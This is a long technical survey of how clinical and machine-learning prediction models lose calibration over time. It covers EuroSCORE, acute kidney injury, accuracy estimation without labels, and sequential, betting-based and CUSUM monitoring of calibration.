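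Label shift alone cannot produce this pattern, because it moves a frozen model's average prediction in the same direction as the base rate. Here the two moved in opposite directions, so the risk for patients with the same recorded characteristics must have changed. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports similar evidence from 15 years of a national series. Hospital mortality among patients over 80 halved, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE remained high. The paper attributes the fall to better surgical and anaesthetic care, and adds that patients may have become fitter for their age. Any gain in fitness that the score does not record would be a change in an omitted variable, like smoking in the earlier example.

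Errors of this size matter for audits as well as individual patients. Suppose an auditor in 2011 compared each hospital's deaths with the number EuroSCORE predicted. A hospital with twice the average mortality for its mix of patients would have had an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.74 and appeared to be doing better than expected.

EuroSCORE's predictions were already too high in 2001, about two years after its publication. Part of that error may reflect differences between Britain and the countries that supplied the original data, but part may be due to the model's age. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model fitted to several years of data during a steady trend is calibrated to the middle of those years rather than the end. With five years of data and a drift of 7% a year, a new model would have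 an observed-to-predicted ratio of about 0.83 on the day data collection ended. The updated version, EuroSCORE II, came 13 years after the original.

### Kidney injury and other hospital predictions

EuroSCORE is a single regression model, so its history cannot show whether another kind of model would have stayed calibrated longer. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) compares seven models that predict whether a patient will develop acute kidney injury in hospital. Researchers built the models with different methods from the same data, the 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, then tested each one, unchanged, on admissions from the following nine years.

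All seven models kept their ability to rank patients, with an AUC of roughly 0.75, but all came to overestimate risk. The overestimation grew over the years in the regression models but remained small and stable in the random forest (an average of many decision trees) and the neural network. Those two models also stayed calibrated over a wider range of probabilities.

Van Calster and colleagues report that the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model whose average prediction stayed at 7.7% would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.81, a much smaller error than EuroSCORE's. However, patients also got older, and more had a history of diabetes or cancer. A model that used these as risk factors would have had a higher average prediction by the end, and therefore a lower ratio.

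The study linked the growing overestimation to the outcome becoming less common, and the differences between methods to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome.

A second set of models gave similar results. *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) applied seven methods to 2006 admissions to predict death within 30 days. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, reports that every method lost calibration, but random forests and neural networks lost less than regressions. For mortality, random forests and neural networks were less sensitive to changes in the mix of patients.

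These methods may drift less because they can learn combinations of risk factors that a standard regression leaves out. Their predictions would then be closer to each patient's true risk, and so less affected by a change in the mix of patients. But this can't be the whole explanation. In the mortality data, one form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest, and it differed from ordinary regression only by a penalty on large coefficients. That penalty limits overfitting but doesn't add combinations of risk factors.

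Other studies favour regression. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression had a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees (sequences of trees in which each corrects the previous ones) had slopes between 0.88 and 0.93. These errors are small. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.88, a stated risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 87%. The trees' predictions were too extreme, whereas those of the veterans' models were mainly too high on average. These are partly different kinds of error, so a method that does well on one could do badly on the other. The evidence that machine learning models keep their calibration longer therefore comes mostly from one hospital system.

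Some losses of calibration have no practical effect. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium across several hospitals. The AUCs were stable. The calibration of the sepsis and delirium models shifted, but their clinical utility did not change. The researchers measured utility with decision curve analysis, which weighs correct treatments against needless ones at a range of thresholds. A wrong probability affects treatment only if it puts the patient on the wrong side of the threshold. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, a patient with a true risk of 50% is treated whether the model predicts 50% or 60%.

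Selection probably affects this literature too. EuroSCORE attracted attention because its calibration had drifted so far, and a model that stayed calibrated for a decade would be a less interesting subject for a paper. EuroSCORE shows how much calibration a model can lose in ten years of routine use, but the typical loss is likely to be smaller.

### An extreme case

A much larger loss appears in a study of chronic kidney disease. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five classifiers on data from 400 patients at a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On 61 test patients from the same data, all five had an AUC of 1.00, and after recalibration their ECEs were between 0% and 2.2%. On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, 23 of whom had the disease, the AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, about as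 good as guessing. The ECEs rose to between 68% and 76%.

The difference in disease frequency, which Eniolade considers the most direct cause, cannot explain errors of this size. A forecaster who gave every Boston patient the old base rate of 62.5% would have been wrong by only 39 points. Label shift also would not have hurt the best of these models, the recalibrated random forest. It had an AUC of 1.00 and an ECE of 0% on the original data, so its probabilities were all 0 or 1 and all correct, and a new base rate does not change such probabilities.

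Instead, the models seem to have given almost every patient in Boston a probability of disease near 100%. Giving all 97 patients a probability of 100% would produce an ECE of 76.3%, because 74 of them did not have the disease. The logistic regression's ECE was 76.1%. The study also computed prediction sets, which are sets of possible outcomes meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. Each of the logistic regression's sets held one outcome, which was correct for 23.7% of patients. The same share of patients had the disease, as we would expect if that outcome was always "diseased".

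The models therefore received faulty inputs. Seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian patients, most of whom were ill. A feature recorded on different scales at the two hospitals could have had the same effect. The definition of the disease may also have differed, since the Boston labels came from a formula for kidney function.

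Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test rather than an estimate of clinical performance. The Boston records are a public demonstration sample meant for developing software. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the logistic regression's ECE runs from 67% to 84%. The perfect internal scores are also a reason for caution, because real diagnostic problems are rarely that easy. The study is mainly useful as an example of a data problem that perfect scores on the original data did not reveal.

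### Patterns across fields

In the hospital follow-ups, models could still rank patients by risk, but their probabilities became inaccurate. The same seems to happen when models are used in new places. Van Calster and colleagues, who consider calibration generally more vulnerable than ranking, describe a model of death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUC was a respectable 0.77, but its observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65 and its calibration slope was 0.50. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a study of thyroid cancer, reports an AUC of nearly 0.90 and a slope of 0.30 at a new hospital. With that slope and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 66%.

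The pattern does not hold when inputs are damaged or missing. Accuracy fell along with calibration in the image experiments, the AUC fell in the advertising test, and ranking failed completely in Boston. A sudden collapse in AUC is therefore a reason to check the input data before adjusting the probabilities.

The clinical models usually overestimated risk because outcomes improved after the models were developed, while the image models were usually overconfident because their accuracy fell faster than their confidence. Models can also err in the opposite direction. For the COVID-19 model, the 95% range for the observed-to-expected ratio in a new group of patients was 0.23 to 1.89. At the low end, the model predicts more than four times as many deaths as occur, and at the high end, it predicts about half as many.

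## Checking a model before outcomes are known

Researchers measured all of these losses by comparing predictions with outcomes. A hospital that uses a model today may wait a month or ten years for the outcomes. Until then it has the inputs of the new cases, the model's predictions for them, and old cases whose outcomes it knows. It can use these data to detect that the cases have changed and, with further assumptions, to estimate the model's accuracy, but it cannot tell from the data alone whether the model is still calibrated.

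### Two worlds with the same inputs

Suppose a model predicts the risk of catching a disease, and no patient's risk is above 50%. In two possible futures, the same kinds of patients arrive in the same proportions as before, but in one every patient's risk is unchanged and in the other a more contagious strain has doubled every risk. The model's predictions depend only on the inputs, so they are the same in both futures. A test that uses only inputs and predictions is therefore equally likely to raise an alarm in either future, however many patients it covers.

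A developer can solve this problem only by making an assumption that rules out one of the futures. Assuming covariate shift rules out the doubling by definition. Assuming label shift also rules it out if the inputs carry any information about the disease, because with a higher base rate, more patients would then look like earlier cases.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version. They suppose that a developer knows exactly the old distribution of inputs and outcomes and the new distribution of inputs. The developer can then work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new data if and only if these facts, together with the assumed kind of shift, leave only one possible $Q(Y\mid X)$. If two were possible, some classifier would have a different accuracy under each. In this sense, estimating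 accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier.

Even the choice between two standard assumptions matters. Suppose half of a clinic's patients had influenza, and 80% of those with influenza and 20% of the others had a fever. A model whose only input is fever learns to predict an influenza risk of 80% with fever and 20% without. Later, the share of patients with a fever falls from 50% to 32%. Under covariate shift, the model is still calibrated. Under label shift, the base rate must have fallen to 20%, since $0.2\times80\%+0.8\times20\%=32\%$, and the true risks are now 50% with fever and 6% without. The inputs fit both explanations equally well. Garg and colleagues make the same point with a mixture of two bell curves and conclude that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

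Covariate shift does not by itself ensure that a model will work on new cases, even when their inputs closely resemble the old ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points spaced equally along a line. Old cases, none of which has the outcome, alternate with new cases, all of which have it. The risk at each point is the same before and after the shift, so covariate shift holds, and the two sets of inputs are almost impossible to distinguish if the points are close together. Yet a classifier trained on the old cases is wrong about nearly all of the new ones.

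With enough data the same inputs would start to recur, but "enough" can be an absurd number. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove a lower bound for learning a classifier under covariate shift. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of different inputs that can occur. Assume that every kind of case was at least half as common in the old data as in the new, and that some classifier in a simple, known family makes no errors on the new data. Even then, in the worst case, no algorithm can get its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ if the old cases with outcomes and the new cases without them together number fewer than

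$$\sqrt{(1-2(\varepsilon+\delta))\,|\mathcal X|}.$$

With 60 yes-or-no inputs and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, that is about 830 million cases. The theorem is about learning a new classifier, but checking an old one runs into much the same difficulty. If hardly any combination of inputs occurs twice, we can learn little about the new cases by assuming that each combination's risk stays constant.

Real risks usually vary more smoothly than this, so a developer can learn about one patient from similar ones. Smoothness is a further assumption, and relying on it can still require a lot of data. The lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) give an error bound for a method that copies the outcome of the most similar old case. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $m$ is the number of old cases and $d$ the number of inputs. With nine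 inputs, halving that term takes about 1,000 times as many old cases.

### Testing for a change in the inputs

A two-sample test checks only whether the old and new cases come from the same distribution. It doesn't use the outcomes, so it needs no assumption about them but also provides no information about them.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of running such tests on images. An image has too many pixels for most tests to work well, so the researchers first reduced it to a few numbers. The best reduction overall was the output of the classifier itself. A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities for each image, and for each of the ten the researchers measured the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions:

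$$Z=\sup_z\,|F_{\text{old}}(z)-F_{\text{new}}(z)|.$$

The ten Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests each used a significance level of 0.5% to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5% or less.

They then simulated shifts in two collections of small images by adding noise, rotating and moving the images, altering them to fool the network, or removing some images from one class. The table shows the share of runs in which the test on classifier outputs detected the shift.

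| Shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated shifts | 28% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Large shifts | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Medium shifts | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| One class became rarer | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |

The shift in the last row, which is also part of the "small" row, is the closest to label shift. A test on 100 cases would usually miss it. Another method is to train a second classifier to tell old images from new ones and check whether it beats guessing. This method did worse with small samples, detecting 21% of all shifts from 100 images, but it detected 67% from 10,000.

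The test rejects for smaller gaps as the samples grow. With 10,000 old images and 100 new ones, the gap $Z$ has to exceed about 17 percentage points before the test rejects at the 0.5% level. With 10,000 new images, about 2.5 points are enough, and with a million of each, a quarter of a point is enough. A busy service will therefore get alarms for differences too small to matter.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless alarms in their own data. One collection had photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They used views between 0° and 175° as old data and views from the other side as new data, and the tests clearly detected the difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. The tests also raised an alarm on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test images are supposed to come from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly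 to the right. (The researchers judged harm by accuracy, so a change in calibration could have escaped them.)

Measuring the size of a change avoids alarms that are due only to large samples. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe a software library for health data that compares batches by their Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$, it is

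$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad D(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}.$$

But a distance between inputs doesn't measure calibration error. In the earlier example, the riskier of two groups grew from half of the patients to 80%. The distance is 0.27 for both predictors, although only the one that gave everyone the same risk lost its calibration.

Testing only the outputs would miss the shift with that predictor, because it gives everyone 30% both before and after. A test on the patients' recorded inputs would rightly raise an alarm. Running both tests takes little effort, though an alarm from either is only a reason to investigate.

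### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some methods estimate how often a classifier is right on the new cases. Comparing that estimate with its mean confidence (the average probability it gives to its most likely class) shows whether the classifier is overconfident on average.

The simplest estimate of a model's accuracy is its mean confidence. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) states that this works provided the scores are calibrated on the current data. The method can't check calibration, because it assumes that accuracy equals mean confidence and so always reports zero overconfidence.

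Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, avoids the circle by using confidence only to order the cases. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on held-out old cases with known outcomes, and record its error rate and its confidence in each prediction.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of old cases with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate.
3. Count the share of new cases with confidence below $t$. This share is the estimated error rate on the new data.

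Suppose accuracy on the old cases is 90%. We then set the threshold so that 10% of the old confidences fall below it. If 25% of the new confidences fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new cases is 75%. If the mean confidence on the new cases is 85%, the classifier appears overconfident by 10 points. With 1,000 new cases, the standard error of the 25% is about 1.4 points, so chance alone would not explain a 10-point gap.

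The method does not assume that every case below the threshold is wrong. Writing $s$ for the confidence, the exact error rate is

$$P(\text{wrong})=P(s<t)+P(\text{wrong},\,s\ge t)-P(\text{right},\,s<t).$$

ATC keeps only the first term, so its estimate is exact when the last two cancel. It sets the threshold so that they cancel on the old data, and assumes that they still cancel on the new data. If, in the example, 5% of the new cases are right despite low confidence and 15% are wrong despite high confidence, the true error rate is 35%, and the classifier is overconfident by 20 points rather than 10.

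The assumption often holds well enough in experiments. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on many image and text datasets, using a version that replaces confidence with a score based on all the class probabilities. On versions of ImageNet whose images had been collected or drawn differently, its estimates were off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 for mean confidence, both after temperature scaling. ATC did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar members, such as when a classifier trained to recognise dogs is shown new breeds. On four datasets of this kind, its average error was between 7 and 18 points, compared with 22 to 30 for mean confidence.

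Theory covers only special cases. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in a simple model where a classifier relies on an informative feature and a misleading one, and the link between the misleading feature and the outcome changes. If the range of the informative feature also shrinks, ATC overestimates accuracy.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that both ATC and mean confidence require covariate shift. Covariate shift alone does not make their estimates reliable. The predictor that gives everyone a 30% risk is 70% confident that each patient will stay well. When the riskier group grows, its confidence stays at 70% while its accuracy falls to 58%, and no rule based on confidence can detect the change.

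Under concept shift, ATC's estimate can even move in the wrong direction. The heart surgery score from the previous section gave nearly all patients a risk below 50%, so its most likely class was survival and its error rate was roughly the death rate. A threshold set at the start of the British and Irish series would have been chosen so that the number of patients with predicted risks above it matched the number of deaths. Predicted risks then rose for a decade, so more patients would probably have crossed the threshold, and ATC would have estimated that mortality was rising when it was actually falling.

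Comparing mean confidence with accuracy can miss miscalibration even when the estimate of accuracy is perfect. Suppose label shift is the right explanation in the influenza example. Diagnosing influenza whenever a patient has a fever is still right 80% of the time, and the model's mean confidence is still 80%, so the comparison shows no gap. But the model's predicted risks are 30 points too high for patients with a fever and 14 points too high for the rest. These errors cancel because the model is overconfident when it predicts influenza and underconfident when it predicts no influenza. Making the comparison separately for each predicted class would reveal the problem, but that requires a good estimate of accuracy for each class.

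If the accuracy estimate is good, a developer can also correct the classifier by raising the temperature until mean confidence matches the estimate. Bahi tried a correction of this kind on networks of linked items. It halved the calibration gap on simulated shifts but was unreliable on the five real networks, mainly because of the accuracy estimate.

### Comparing independently trained models

When two classifiers trained on the same task disagree about a case, at least one of them is wrong. We can count these disagreements without knowing the outcomes. The count is not an error rate, because two models can agree and both be wrong, but Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use the count.

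They started from an earlier finding. On many pairs of old and new datasets, plotting each model's new accuracy against its old accuracy gives almost a straight line, once the function $\Phi^{-1}$ (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution) has stretched both axes. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of models in the same way. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, and with nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$. The developer can therefore fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy:

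$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b.$$

For photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 90% accuracy on the old data, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, which the line maps to 0.88, or an estimated accuracy of 81%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%. The two lines differed more on a second version of the CIFAR-10 photographs, where the same calculation gives 80% with the agreement line and 76% with the line fitted to the true accuracies.

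The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates from a refined version of the method that also uses each model's agreement with the others.

| New data | Agreement | ATC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Second version of CIFAR-10 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Cancer tissue | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
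| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

ATC was slightly better in a few other tests, including one on ImageNet photographs. The last two rows are the datasets where accuracy did not follow a line. Agreement did not follow one either, so a developer could have seen in advance that the estimates there were doubtful, a check that is not possible with ATC.

Even a good fit cannot rule out concept shift. If every risk doubles while the inputs stay the same, each pair of models agrees exactly as often as before. All the points then lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so the estimated accuracy does not change. The method also relies on a pattern that Baek and colleagues observed across more than 20 datasets but do not claim is universal.

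It also seems to work only for neural networks. For random forests, logistic regression and other older methods, the lines for agreement and accuracy differed, which excludes many of the clinical models in use. The computation needed to train many networks is less of an obstacle, because saved copies from different stages of a single training run can replace independent models. With these copies, the average error was 2.2 points on one set of photographs and 3.6 on another.

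### Recent comparisons

Newer work mostly combines several signals. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares many estimators across models, datasets and kinds of shift, and finds that estimators using both confidence and the variety of predicted classes consistently do better than those using only one. Variety helps because a failing classifier may put almost every case into the same few classes with high confidence. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class and average several confidence scores. They report the best results so far on several measures, including accuracy and AUC, though they were evaluating their own tool.

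Success on benchmarks may not carry over to data that change over time. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) follows a model trained once on January data from Telegram, a messaging service, and compares its confidence with its true error rate each month. In January its mean confidence was 79% and its error rate 13%, so it was underconfident by 8 points. By May the error rate had risen to 35% but mean confidence had fallen only to 76%, so the model was overconfident by 10 points. Between March and May, confidence rose slightly while the error rate climbed by 7 points. A common way of estimating accuracy is to add the drop in confidence to the initial error rate, which would have given an error rate of 16% for May.

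A second model, trained on Reddit data from 2019, shows a similar gap. Over four years its error rate rose from 15% to 35% while its confidence fell by less than 3 points. For this model, ranking the years by confidence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy (rank correlation 0.90), so a team could have used confidence to see that the model was getting worse, but not by how much.

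Concept shift would explain such a pattern, although the figures alone are not proof. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, identifies concept shift as the change that confidence monitoring misses, because a model can stay confident in predictions that have become wrong. Estimates may still be reliable if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes gradually and smoothly, but not if it changes abruptly.

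*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for prediction sets and recommends stating the assumed kind of shift before choosing a method. If nobody can justify such an assumption, a team needs outcomes for at least some of the new cases, though possibly not many. Rabanser and colleagues found that checking only the images that looked most typical of the new data gave a good approximation of the new accuracy, with 100 to 1,000 times fewer outcomes than images.

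## Monitoring calibration as outcomes arrive

Once outcomes arrive, a team can compare the predicted probabilities with the observed frequencies without assuming any particular kind of shift. But small samples vary by chance, and a team that checks often enough will eventually mistake a chance deviation for a loss of calibration.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Take a model that gives every patient a 10% risk. A two-sided test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a change in the true rate from $p_0=10\%$ to $p_1$ after about

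$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

outcomes. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 86 outcomes, and detecting a rise to 12% takes about 1,850. A clinic with 20 patients a week would collect the first number in about a month and the second in almost two years.

The formula assumes a single test at a time fixed in advance. If the clinic instead tests each week's patients separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%, for a calibrated model.

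Retesting all the accumulated data every week gives fewer false alarms, because successive tests share most of their data, but the error rate still climbs. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated recomputing a standard confidence bound as data came in. The bound's intended error rate was 10%, but the share of runs with at least one error soon passed that.

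The clinic could divide the 5% equally among its 52 tests, which is called a Bonferroni correction. Each weekly test would then need about 176 outcomes, instead of 86, to detect a rise to 20%.

### Betting against the stated probabilities

Sequential tests allow a check after every outcome. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is wrong. The model gives an event probability $p$, and the gambler thinks the probability is a different number, $q$. If the event happens, the bet multiplies her wealth by $q/p$, and if it doesn't, by $(1-q)/(1-p)$. Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome according to the gambler divided by its probability according to the model.

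With $p=10\%$ and $q=20\%$, her wealth doubles whenever a patient has the event and falls by a ninth whenever a patient does not. If the model is calibrated, the bet is fair, since $0.1\times2+0.9\times\tfrac89=1$. The team raises the alarm if her wealth ever reaches 20.

If the model is calibrated, Ville's inequality guarantees that the bettor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Fair bets cannot raise her expected wealth above the 1 she started with, but it would exceed $0.05\times20=1$ if she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 and stopped there.

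If the true rate has risen to 20%, the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by $0.2\log2+0.8\log\tfrac89=0.044$ per outcome. It has to reach $\log20=3.0$, which takes about 67 outcomes. The same calculation for a rise to 12%, with a bet on 12%, gives about 1,425. A one-sided test with a single look would need about 69 and 1,470 outcomes for 80% power, so constant checking costs little here. (The comparison is rough, because 67 and 1,425 are averages and some runs take much longer.)

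These figures assume that the gambler bets on the right alternative. The table shows what happens when she does not.

| Bet | True rate rises to 20% | True rate rises to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| On 20% | 67 outcomes | Wealth shrinks |
| On 12% | 162 outcomes | 1,425 outcomes |
| Half the money on each | 83 outcomes | 1,755 outcomes |

A bet on 20% loses money in the long run unless the true rate is above 14.5%, so it would probably never detect a rise to 12%. Splitting the money between bets on different rates protects against this, but half the money then has to grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, so detection takes about a quarter longer.

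The stated probability can differ from patient to patient, and the gambler can change her bets as she learns, as long as she chooses each bet before she knows the outcome. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) uses past outcomes to choose the bets. The forecasts it tests give a whole distribution, such as one for tomorrow's wind speed. For each observed value, the test calculates the probability that the forecast gave to that value or anything lower. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler fits a curve to the past probabilities and bets that the next one will follow it. In simulations with 360 forecasts, the best of these tests had about as much power as standard tests that allow only one look at the data.

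Arnold and colleagues applied the method to forecasts for 22 German weather stations between 2009 and early 2014. For wind speed in Schwerin, the gambler's wealth passed 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts' bias then reversed, her bets based on the earlier bias began to lose, and she finished with almost nothing. A histogram of the whole period looked nearly flat because the two biases had cancelled, so a single test at the end could easily have missed both. The evidence from 2011 is still valid, because calibrated forecasts would have had at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever producing that much wealth. For temperature on the island of Heligoland, her wealth grew mainly in the first half of each year, because the forecasts were biased only then.

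### Detecting a change that comes late

In the calculations so far, the true rate changes on the first day of monitoring. Most deployed models work for a while first, and during that time the gambler loses money. Betting on 20% when the predicted 10% is calibrated lowers the logarithm of her wealth by 0.037 per outcome on average. If the rate rises after 1,000 outcomes, she first has to win back those losses, and the alarm takes about 890 more outcomes instead of 67.

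The CUSUM chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, solves this by not letting losses accumulate. In Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, the chart adds up the logarithms of the same likelihood ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

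$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+W_t).$$

Here $W_t$ is the log likelihood ratio for the outcomes at time $t$. The alternative to the stated probability $p$ is

$$q=\frac{\delta p^\gamma}{\delta p^\gamma+(1-p)^\gamma}.$$

Setting $\delta=2$ doubles the odds, so a stated 10% becomes 18%. Setting $\gamma=\tfrac12$ halves the log-odds, so a stated 90% becomes 75%. This is the error of the worn sensor described earlier.

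With resetting, a false alarm will eventually occur even if the model stays calibrated, and the team can only choose how rare such alarms should be. Franck and colleagues simulate outcomes from the stated probabilities thousands of times and choose the alarm level at each step so that a calibrated model has a fixed chance of triggering it at that step. In their simulations this chance was 0.5%, or about one false alarm in 200 steps. Calibrated models ran for 205 to 234 steps on average before an alarm, and miscalibrated ones for 14 to 43.

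With one outcome per step, the chart took 37 outcomes on average to detect that the true odds were twice the stated odds. But it also raised a false alarm within 41 outcomes in a tenth of the calibrated runs. Operators of a real service would want a much lower false alarm rate and would have to accept slower detection.

Franck and colleagues trained a network to distinguish images of vehicles from images of animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes, then recalibrated it on similar images. They set the chance of a false alarm at 1 in 100,000 per image. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 images. Birds and aeroplanes then made up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm after 33 more. It would have taken longer to detect the change if they had made up a smaller share.

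Detection again depended on which error a chart was designed to find. The charts for predictions that were too extreme and for predictions that were too low both detected the change, but the charts for the opposite errors never raised an alarm. A team that doesn't know which error to expect can run all four, but then has to make each one less sensitive to keep the overall false alarm rate the same.

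A continuously updated calibration curve avoids the need to choose a direction. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that adjusts such a curve slightly after each outcome and monitors its distance from the stated probabilities. The system uses an adaptive window of recent cases to detect rising error. In general, an adaptive window grows while the average error is stable. When the newer cases have a clearly larger error than the older ones, the method raises an alarm and drops the older cases. The remaining cases can then be used to update the model.

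Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the team works, reports that the system was highly accurate in various tests on simulated data. Franck and colleagues say it is limited to logistic regression, whereas Vanderbilt calls it all-purpose. Vanderbilt's description seems right, since a calibration curve needs only predictions and outcomes.

A window of fixed length is simpler. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* checked models for COVID-19 patients in New York on the latest 2,000 patients, moving the window forward by 500 at a time. It updated the models if miscalibration passed a threshold, and they stayed calibrated through successive waves of the pandemic. But in a long window, old cases dilute a recent change. If the death rate rose from 10% to 20% just after a check, the rate in the next window would be only 12.5%.

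### Ignoring harmless changes

With enough outcomes, any of these tests will detect errors too small to affect a decision. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore raise an alarm only when the model's average loss has risen by more than a tolerance that the user chooses. Their method has three steps:

1. Use old cases with known outcomes to calculate an upper bound on the average loss before deployment.
2. After each new outcome, calculate a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound has to hold at all times simultaneously, and methods based on betting can provide one.
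3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance.

If each bound fails with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee requires a loss with a known maximum, such as the Brier score, so it doesn't cover log loss. It holds even if the data keep changing during monitoring, provided a suitable lower bound is used.

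Podkopaev and Ramdas gave distorted handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones and tolerated a rise of 10 percentage points in its error rate. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently set off an alarm, although people would hardly notice the shift. They also monitored prediction sets for photographs. The sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time, and the tolerance was 5 points. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off an alarm.

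However, a rise in loss is different from worsening calibration. As the example of the base-rate forecaster showed, the Brier score can improve because the outcome becomes rarer. If the true rate fell from 10% to 5% and the model still gave everyone a 10% risk, a test for a rising Brier score would miss the change. The heart surgery score also overestimated risk, so this limitation matters in practice. To monitor calibration, a team should use a test that compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and apply a tolerance to the difference.

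Averaging the loss since deployment also makes the method slow to detect late changes. If the error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and then 20%, the running average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any test does. Like the CUSUM chart, this sets a minimum average time between false alarms instead of limiting the probability of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related procedure has a shorter expected delay when the rise in loss is larger.

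*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats a change as harmless if reweighting the old cases can account for it. It starts from a conformal test, which scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the size of the prediction error, and ranks that score among the scores of earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets against this, and her wealth is called a martingale because its expected value stays constant as long as nothing changes.

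An ordinary conformal test raises an alarm for any change in the scores, including an improvement. Prinster and colleagues give more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, so that a mild covariate shift leaves the weighted ranks evenly spread. When they simulated a shift in medical spending data towards cases where the prediction intervals contained the true value more often, only the ordinary test raised an alarm.

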